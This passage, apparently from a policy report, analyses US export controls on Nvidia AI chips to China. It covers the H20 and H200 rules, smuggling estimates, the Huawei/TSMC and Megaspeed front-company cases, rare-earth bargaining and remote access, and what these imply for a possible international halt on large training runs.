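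The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the 2022 rule without asking for comments first, and companies complained. BIS (2023) replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

### Chips designed to fit under the limits

The 2022 rule covered only chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. The link limit mattered for training because a large run is split among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it slowed the H100's links to make the H800, and both modified chips kept the full arithmetic speed of the originals.

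Slow links between chips slow down training, but good engineers can work around them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers set aside part of each chip to manage traffic between chips. This mostly shows that the first version of the controls had a loophole, because it allowed H800 sales, though critics often cite DeepSeek as proof that the controls failed.

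In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed limit, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a license. It also set lower TPP limits for chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without these lower limits, a designer could sell the computing power of one large chip as several small ones. The rule also extended the license requirement to many more countries through which chips might reach China. BIS would presume approval for most buyers in those countries, but not for companies headquartered in China.

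Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368. A chip below 2,400 needed a license only if its density was 3.2 or more, and the H20's was about 2.9. The H20 had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory was faster because the rule didn't limit memory speed. Running a finished model (inference) often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so the H20 was good for inference even though it was poor for training. Chips that are good for inference have since become more useful for training too, because developers now train models partly by having them generate huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones, and much of that work is inference.

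| Nvidia chip | TPP | Links (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | 2.0 | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.4 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.4 | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Allowed until April 2025, and again from that summer under license |
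| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |

Nvidia still designs weaker products to comply with the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of one of them, the RTX Pro 5500 graphics card, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The orders are worth over $35 billion at list price.

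### Washington changes its mind about the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, which in practice stopped the sales. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the administration agreed to allow the sales, and in August Trump announced that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from them. But Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to question it about supposed security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

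Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea that autumn and afterwards said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. This was a much larger concession, since the H200 has nearly seven times the arithmetic speed of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, with a TPP above 30,000, do not.

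The exporter can ship at most half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it has shipped to customers in the United States, so China can get at most a third of what the two countries buy between them. The exporter must also certify that the sale won't delay any American order or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users. The buyer has to screen its own customers, including anyone who uses the chips over a network.

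Finally, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States to confirm that they perform as the exporter described. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but this requirement meant the chips had to enter the country on their way from Taiwan to China, so the government could collect a 25% import tariff on them. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that the arrangement infuriated people who wanted to deny Chinese AI laboratories computing power.

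Some of those people were in Congress. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, and his committee approved it 42 to 2 a week after the H200 rule appeared. The bill would treat AI chips somewhat like weapons, requiring the administration to notify Congress before licensing a sale to China or another adversary and giving Congress 30 days to block the sale with a joint resolution. This would make such sales slower and more embarrassing, but the president could veto the resolution, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to stop the sale.

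### How many H200s reached China

Almost no Nvidia H200 chips reached China in the first six months. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing was holding up the sales.

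ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). As James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, explained, each company's US license was thought to allow up to 100,000, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland. By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and sources told Reuters that another 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. (US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip can satisfy Washington there and still need permission to enter the mainland.)

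Nvidia's accounts make the Hong Kong number hard to believe. The company sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If that had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, while Chinese buyers were paying about $35,000 per chip on the unofficial market a year earlier. At $25,000 to $40,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys between 60,000 and 96,000. So Nvidia probably sold fewer than 100,000 that quarter, and a few tens of thousands reached the mainland. The Hong Kong stockpile may include chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold, or it may be smaller than people say.

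On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), her predecessor, Jensen Huang, who had negotiated the H200 deal, resigned the week before her statement and was back in charge by December 4.

These deliveries are small for a company at the frontier but not trivial. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so a developer with 10,000 of them could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about nine and a half months. With the full allowance of 100,000, it would take about a month.

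### How much computing power China has

China's share of the AI compute sold since 2022 is about 10%, compared with America's 72%. Using a stricter count, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so just over 5% would be around 900,000.

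The 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would raise the Chinese share to about 9%.

Chinese developers have complained about the shortage for years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek said the model's knowledge of the world was narrower because it had been trained with less compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote enormous amounts to research. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

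Prices are stronger evidence of a chip shortage in China than complaints from developers who are behind, because those developers have an obvious motive to blame their hardware. According to AsiaOne, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s by the end of October 2026, three times the price a year earlier. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Part of the H200 premium comes from China's own import restrictions, but Blackwell chips are scarce there because the US forbids their sale.

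### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Users of the website Arena compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. The gap there had shrunk to 2.7 percentage points by March 2026, from between 17.5 and 31.6 in early 2023, according to *US vs China*, a website that compiles figures from the AI Index. Arena voters mostly ask everyday questions, so their votes probably understate the gap on hard technical work.

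The seven-month lag is shorter than the difference in hardware would suggest. If China's largest training runs were a seventh the size of America's, in line with the 10% and 72% shares, and both grew fivefold a year, China would reach a given size about 15 months after the United States. Its models are only half that far behind because a follower has advantages that don't depend on chips. It can read published research, skip experiments that failed elsewhere, and train its models on the outputs of the leader's models.

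Much of what a developer learns with larger computers soon becomes useful to developers with smaller ones. So even if the controls widen the gap in computing power every year, the gap in AI ability may stay at seven months. That would limit how well chip controls could keep a rival from building dangerous AI.

### Other explanations for the lag

American companies also have more money. Six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China. With so much less funding, a Chinese startup would have bought fewer chips than OpenAI even if Nvidia had been free to sell them.

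American developers were also ahead before the controls began, and access to chips isn't enough to catch up. European developers have been able to buy any chip Nvidia makes, yet none has overtaken the best Chinese developers.

The investment figures make Chinese AI companies look shorter of money than they are, though, because they mostly count investment in startups and leave out what large companies spend from their own profits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered $35 billion of RTX Pro cards, nearly three times all the private AI investment in China in 2025. Companies willing to spend that much on second-rate chips would presumably have bought better ones if the controls had allowed it. The controls are therefore probably the main reason China's biggest technology companies have so little computing power, but it is much less certain that they explain why those companies' models are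 seven months behind.

Settling the question would require comparing China with an otherwise identical China that could buy chips freely. A partial test is to see how the lag changes after a sudden change in supply, allowing for the year or so it takes to install chips and train a model on them. The halt in H20 sales in April 2025 was one such change, but the H20 was a weak chip for training and the halt lasted only a few months. The H200 deal would have been a much better test, but Beijing kept most of the chips out. If several hundred thousand H200s had gone into Chinese data centers in early 2026 and the lag had then shrunk in 2027, that would have been good evidence that the controls had been holding China back.

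A second comparison would be among Chinese developers, some of which have large numbers of chips abroad while others have almost none. If the controls matter, the developers with better access should be releasing better models. But the companies with chips abroad are also the richest, so money could again explain any difference.

### Whether the controls help China's chipmakers

Huang has argued for years that the controls hurt the United States. In April 2026 he said on a podcast that "to concede that market" was a disservice to the country. He reasons that Chinese customers who can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, that Huawei will use the revenue to improve its chips, and that developers around the world will eventually write software for those chips instead of Nvidia's.

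Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Epoch AI found that after sales of Nvidia's H20 chip stopped, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' advertised speeds. When Nvidia shipped its first H200s to China in August 2026, it still told investors to expect no data-center revenue from the country (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

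The lost sales are probably the weakest part of the argument. Memory and packaging limit how many AI chips anyone can make, and Nvidia has had no trouble finding customers for the ones it gets. It sold most of the chips it didn't sell in China to other buyers. The lost sales would matter more if demand elsewhere fell, and the RTX Pro order suggests China would still be a very large market for chips that companies in other countries don't want.

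Huawei's progress is a better argument, but Huawei has so far been unable to supply the customers it has gained. It could dominate the Chinese market and still leave it badly short of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory.

Both sides cite Beijing's treatment of the H200 as evidence. Huang's supporters say it shows the controls have already done their damage, because China no longer wants American chips even when it can buy them. Supporters of the controls say China was always going to favor its own suppliers, so selling it better chips would have given it more computing power without slowing Huawei down.

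In July, the technology news site *The Information* reported that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, only for training, and wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference. The Chinese government seems to want to guarantee Huawei customers for the work Huawei's chips can do, while still needing Nvidia for the rest. If so, the United States has more leverage over training than over inference, and will probably keep it for longer.

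It also means that Beijing is saving its American chips for frontier training, which a halt would have to prevent. Under the assumptions used earlier, 200,000 H200s could complete a training run of about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, slightly larger than the estimate for Grok 4.

### China's rare-earth controls

China has its own chokepoint because it refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in products such as powerful magnets and chipmaking equipment. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, adds that more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China.

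China has used this position repeatedly. In December 2024, a day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use these materials. In April 2025, during a fight over tariffs, China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths.

The biggest confrontation started on September 30, 2025, when BIS published the affiliates rule. BIS keeps a list of foreign companies that Americans can't supply without a license. Before the rule, a listed company could often avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. The rule extended them to any company at least half owned by listed companies.

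Nine days later China announced its broadest controls yet. They covered five more rare earths and, for the first time, goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains. The United States uses the same legal device on foreign chips. China also said it would decide case by case whether to allow rare earths for making the most advanced chips.

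Under a truce between Trump and Xi, Washington suspended the affiliates rule and Beijing suspended its October controls in November 2025, each for a year. On November 9, 2026, each government extended its suspension until January 10, 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026; AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Two weeks later China extended until January 27 its separate suspension of a ban on gallium, germanium and antimony (Wang, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). The licensing requirement from April 2025 was never part of the truce and still applies.

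The United States gave up a rule that would have made its chip controls harder to evade, and got rare earths in return. The trade may have been reasonable, but a government can make one like it only if it regards chip controls as one interest among many. A control meant to prevent a catastrophe would have to survive this kind of bargaining for as long as the danger lasted. It would also provoke more bargaining, because a country facing a complete cutoff would have little reason to hold back any of its leverage.

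Such a fight would hurt China too. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

Rare earths could also let China slow American AI projects. If it enforced the October 2025 controls strictly against advanced chip factories, it could disrupt production in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Foreign companies would look for other suppliers, just as Chinese companies have looked for alternatives to ASML, but until they found them, China would have some influence over how quickly the global supply of AI chips grew. If the two governments ever wanted to limit that growth together, each could withhold supplies the other needs.

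### A control that favors one side

BIS opens its H200 rule by stating the need to maintain America's technological superiority, and the conditions follow from that purpose. An exporter must show that American customers will get their chips first. The rule doesn't limit how large a model a Chinese buyer can train, provided that the buyer isn't working for the military or otherwise barred from buying the chips, and it doesn't restrict AI development by American companies.

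As a result, a chip that Nvidia can't sell to Alibaba is likely to end up in an American data center. The controls change who has the chips but have little effect on how many there are. If any company might build a dangerous AI by accident, moving a chip from a developer that is seven months behind to one at the frontier could increase the risk.

The usual reply is that if American developers are seven months ahead, they can spend some of those months on safety and still keep their lead. That would be valuable, but only if they actually slowed down, which the controls don't require. The American companies would also still be racing one another, however large their lead over China.

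Chinese companies keep the chips they already have, including the A800s and H800s they bought before the 2023 revision, their H20s, and whatever H200s got through. Since November 19, 2026, BIS has also required licenses for chips in foreign data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. That rule doesn't cover hardware inside China either. China has 900,000 H100-equivalents, and a project that obtained a tenth of them could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

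## Chips obtained through front companies: Huawei at TSMC and Megaspeed in Singapore

Export controls depend on sellers knowing who will end up with the chips. A foundry or chip designer knows its direct customer, but that customer can pass the chips on, and some customers may exist mainly to do so. In one of the largest known cases, a Chinese design company ordered processors from TSMC that turned up inside Huawei's AI chips. In another, a young Singapore company called Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, and US officials suspect that some of it went to China.

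### How TSMC processors ended up at Huawei

Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020, so its later AI chips were supposed to come from Chinese factories. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to learn who made them, opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and found a TSMC processor inside. TechInsights told TSMC, which told the US government.

TSMC matched the processor to a design it had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese company with ties to the cryptocurrency-hardware maker Bitmain, and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. Huawei said TSMC had made no chips for it since the 2020 restrictions took effect. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo to its Entity List of foreign companies that suppliers need a license to serve. The physical evidence shows that a Huawei product contained TSMC processors,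 but it is only an allegation that Sophgo ordered them on Huawei's behalf.

CSIS reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of these processors and that Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim, then at the research organization RAND, estimated that the number was closer to three million.

Two million processors would be enough for one million of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C chips, which use two each. People in the industry told CSIS that about three-quarters of these chips survived packaging, which would leave about 750,000 working chips. On paper, a 910C has about 80% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so these would be equivalent to about 600,000 H100s, provided Huawei could get enough high-bandwidth memory for them. At its 2025 rate of production, Huawei would need about a year and a half to make that much computing power.

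TSMC may not have known that the chips were for Huawei. A foundry makes chips from a layout file that the customer sends. Whether TSMC needed a license depended on the finished chip's speed and purpose, and it mostly had to trust its customer about both. But it had a strong financial reason to ask more questions, because US law allows a penalty of up to twice the value of the illegal sales. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay more than $1 billion.

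### What foundries now have to check

The foundry due-diligence rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, reversed the burden of proof. A foundry must now presume that any processor printed with 16-nanometer or finer technology is a restricted AI chip. It can escape that presumption if BIS trusts the chip's designer. Otherwise the foundry itself, or a packaging company that BIS has approved, must package the chip outside China and attest that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion. (For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.)

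Counting transistors was a sensible choice because the foundry can calculate the number from the chip's size and transistor density, without relying on the customer, who can lie about what the chip is for.

The exception for trusted designers was weaker. BIS named a few dozen large companies, such as Nvidia and Apple, but also let foundries trust any other designer headquartered in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, so long as its ultimate parent wasn't Chinese. From April 2026, those other designers were supposed to apply to BIS for approval. Until then, a company could qualify largely by having the right address and owner on paper, which are fairly easy to arrange.

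BIS tightened the exceptions in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says the rule restored Biden-era restrictions that keep Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung. He says the government had not fully enforced those restrictions.

If foundries follow the rule, repeating the Sophgo order at the same scale should be much harder, but the rule doesn't affect the processors Huawei already has. The case came to light because Huawei sells its chips and TechInsights was able to get one. If a project kept its chips in its own data center, an outside laboratory would have none to take apart.

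### How Megaspeed became a large Nvidia customer

In November 2023, a newly incorporated Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed, a data-center company, from a holding company owned by Megaspeed's then head, Alice Huang. Three weeks earlier, BIS had extended its chip controls to Chinese companies' operations outside China. Four days after the transfer, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. McGuire takes these dates from reporting by *The New York Times*.

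According to McGuire, Megaspeed had no customers, had never run a data center, and ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars, and spent them on AI chips. Its suppliers did not need an export license because Megaspeed was a Singaporean company on paper.

McGuire calls Megaspeed a Chinese shell company. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. The timing of the ownership change is suspicious, but it doesn't prove a violation. Companies often restructure to fit new rules, which is legal if the new owner is what it says it is.

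In October 2025, a letter from Senator Cotton's office to the US government summarized reporters' findings about Megaspeed. The company had bought nearly 2% of the data-center hardware that Nvidia sold worldwide in a year, yet its offices in Malaysia and Singapore were almost empty, and its executives lived mostly in China. US officials had found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. US officials also noticed that Megaspeed was importing more chips than its known data centers could hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*.

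Comparing chip imports with the buildings available to house them is a good way to look for diversion, because AI chips need a lot of space and electricity. But the comparison can't show where the missing chips went, and some may have been in storage until a building was ready.

### What the US government did about Megaspeed

The public knew little about the official investigation until November 17, 2026, when the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published a joint statement. Commerce had opened an inquiry in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took charge of a criminal investigation.

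According to McGuire, Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving AI chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia's decision. One possible source was Aivres, a California server maker that had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers. Aivres is an affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server company that has been on the Entity List since 2023. McGuire says suppliers could still sell chips to Aivres without a license because the controls didn't cover sales to Chinese companies inside the United States. Nvidia now says it has no plans to sell to Aivres.

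BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, and will normally refuse licenses to supply them. One of the six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. In the rule, BIS cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), but does not say that any of them diverted a chip. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted chips.

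Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges in the case as of December 1, seventeen months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. One explanation, which unnamed officials gave *The New York Times*, is that Commerce paused its work in 2025 because the Justice Department asked it to. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". The report includes both accounts, along with a complaint from Singapore's government, which asked Washington for help in September 2025 and says it received little.

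If the pause happened, it may have been justified, since prosecutors often prefer to let a suspect carry on while they gather evidence. But someone trying to prevent a dangerous training run would want the shipments to stop on the first day, even if that ruined the criminal case.

### What the Megaspeed records show

On December 1, 2026, Reuters reported on internal records of 110 contract approvals at Megaspeed in 2024 and 2025, worth a total of $13.3 billion. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), the total combines hardware orders with deposits and loans, and includes about $300 million of agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. The $13.3 billion is therefore not the value of the chips Megaspeed bought.

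One entry records a $1.52 billion order, under an agreement with Apex, for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That is about $3.5 million per system, roughly the price of a rack of 72 chips, so the order was probably for about 32,000 chips. Each does about 2.4 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the order would be equivalent to around 75,000 H100s. Working together, the chips could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in less than six weeks.

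The records don't show any hardware reaching China or who used the chips, according to *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Much of this business may have been legal, since Chinese companies could rent chips in Southeast Asia until the November 2026 rule.

The best public evidence that chips went into China comes from a different report, Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which says that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. If these were full-strength Blackwells, which Nvidia may not sell in China, somebody broke the rules to get them there, but they did not necessarily come from Megaspeed.

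### Nvidia's account

Nvidia says that its policy is to follow the export rules and the government's lists of prohibited buyers, and that it is cooperating with the congressional investigations. Jensen Huang answered questions under oath from House committee leaders on December 1 and testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3.

Huang conceded in the House interview that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said Nvidia hadn't known (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). He told the Senate committee that he probably learned around 2025 that smugglers might be taking chips to China. He also said that he hadn't known Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he couldn't answer for the companies that bought chips from his customers. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and according to McGuire, Huang gave no clear answer.

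Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and investors to justify his sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contradicted Huang about when Huang learned of the block on sales to Megaspeed. Huang had said he found out "quite a bit later", but Teter, also under oath, said he had told Huang about the block "right away" and that Huang had accepted it (Inquisitr, 2026, *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed*).

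Investigators will have to work out who is right, and Nvidia's legal liability may depend on the answer. Both possibilities are bad for someone designing a halt. If Nvidia didn't know, even the company with the best records couldn't tell what its largest customer in Southeast Asia was doing. If it did know, a government can't safely leave enforcement to companies that profit from each sale.

Nvidia also argues that smuggling isn't worthwhile, because the company provides no service or support for diverted systems. In March 2026, a spokesperson called diversion "a losing proposition across the board", according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026). Lack of support surely makes smuggled chips less useful, but other companies now offer repairs. Reuters found in July 2025 that demand for repairs to banned Nvidia products was booming in China, as Cherney noted later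 that year.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

No one can count smuggled chips directly. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated from press reports and other public evidence that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Experts who spoke to *The New York Times* for its 2025 article *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* suggested a total of "perhaps hundreds of thousands."

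Epoch AI's newer median, 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, covers a longer period and measures computing power instead of the number of chips. One Blackwell chip counts as more than two H100s, so the two medians may disagree less than they seem to, and the higher one doesn't necessarily mean that smugglers moved several times as many chips.

Prosecutions give a lower number, but one with better evidence behind it. By November 2026 the Justice Department had charged 17 people in six investigations since the start of the second Trump administration, over chips worth billions of dollars. Two of the cases are much larger than anything before them:

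- In December 2025 prosecutors announced that they had broken up a ring that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips to China. Many were H200s, as The Wire China reported, and President Trump announced the same day that he would let Nvidia sell H200s there legally. The owner of a Texas company had already pleaded guilty.
- In March 2026 the Justice Department announced a $2.5 billion case. It would be the largest export-control violation in US history if prosecutors prove it, according to Moolenaar (2026), in *Chairman Moolenaar’s Opening Statement*.

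At $35,000 a chip, the two cases together involve about 76,000 chips. If most were Blackwells, which provide more computing power per dollar, the total could be around 130,000 H100-equivalents. These totals are between a tenth and a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate, even assuming, generously, that every chip reached China. Either prosecutors have found only a small part of the smuggling or Epoch AI's estimate is too high, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which.

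BIS is small for this job. Congress gave it about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, less than a tenth of the value of the goods in the March case. It has fewer than 600 employees, who also handle exports of machine tools, aircraft parts and everything else under its rules. CNAS pointed out in 2025 that a single BIS officer covered all of Southeast Asia, where many of the suspected front companies are.

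A larger budget would probably help a good deal with inspections, and it would cost little compared with the value of the chips. But it might not have helped much with Megaspeed. BIS noticed the company in 2024, when it was less than two years old, and had agents in its office by mid-2025. The delay was in deciding to stop everyone else from supplying it.

### What smuggled chips could train

Whether a leak of this size matters depends on what the controls are for. Epoch AI's median estimate is only about 4% of the world's AI compute, but it is a serious leak for the current policy because it would add about 70% to the compute Chinese companies own. A leak of 10,000 chips, at the bottom of the CNAS range, would hardly affect the competition between the two countries.

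A halt has to meet a different standard. One draft US–China agreement to halt large training runs sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, about three times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. A 90-day run of that size takes about 320 H100s, compared with about 32,000 for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

| Chips that leaked | 90-day runs of 10^24 FLOP at once | 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP at once | Share of a 90-day run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP |
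|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (CNAS, low end for 2024) | 31 | Not enough for one | Under 1% |
| 140,000 (CNAS, median for 2024) | About 440 | 4 | 9% |
| 600,000 (Huawei's TSMC processors) | About 1,900 | 19 | 37% |
| 660,000 (Epoch AI, median through 2025) | About 2,050 | 21 | 41% |

The table counts each chip in the CNAS estimate as one H100. It also assumes that the developer can gather the chips in one place, which is harder for larger runs. Smuggled chips arrive in many small lots and go to many buyers, so nobody in China could have put all 660,000 into one project. Even that many chips would take about seven months to finish a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the likely size of the largest runs in late 2026. Smuggling on this scale therefore doesn't enable a Chinese developer to overtake the frontier.

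Gathering 320 chips is much easier. They fit in 40 servers, and at the ratio used earlier they draw about half a megawatt, as much as 400 American homes. At the prices sellers in China were asking in October 2026, 40 servers with H200s would cost about $36 million. The December 2025 ring allegedly handled more than four times that amount.

Chipmakers sold roughly 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025. To keep a forbidden project from getting enough of them for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a government would have had to keep the project's share below about one chip in 320. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit would have been about one in 32,000. No export control on a mass-produced good has come close to that, and BIS has never needed its chip controls to be that strict.

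Fewer chips might be smuggled under a halt than under the present controls. Smugglers today divert chips from an enormous legal trade and sell them in a country whose government has no wish to stop them. If that government had agreed to the halt, its own police would be looking for the buyers. If factories had stopped making AI chips, there would also be no new shipments to divert. Most current buyers of smuggled chips want to run a business, so they might not buy if owning the chips were a crime at home.

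But scarcity would also raise chip prices, making theft from existing data centers more profitable. A halt would have to deal with chips that had leaked before it began, including some whose current owners nobody knows. Tracking devices or software might help with new chips but would come too late for most of those that had already leaked.

Slow enforcement also does more harm under a halt. Seventeen months passed between Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed and the Entity List rule that bound Megaspeed's other suppliers. In that time, a project with enough chips could have finished five consecutive 90-day training runs. The listing cuts off new shipments, but Megaspeed's customers can keep using whatever hardware it had already received.

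## Overseas subsidiaries, rented data centers and the US rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese AI company could legally rent Nvidia's best chips in another country instead of smuggling them into China, and use them over the internet. This is called remote access. Engineers in Hangzhou could, for example, send code and data to a data center in Malaysia, train a model on the chips there, and download the finished model.

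The distance between a company and the data center it uses hardly matters for training. The chips in a training run exchange enormous amounts of data, but that traffic stays inside the data center. The finished model is a file of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry in under half an hour. A ban on shipping chips to China therefore keeps the hardware out of the country, but Chinese companies may still be able to train models on it abroad.

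### Chips bought by subsidiaries abroad

A Chinese company could also try to own chips abroad. Since November 2023, BIS had required a license to sell advanced chips to any company that was based in China or had a parent company there, even if the chips were going to a third country. For example, a seller needed a license to supply the Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company.

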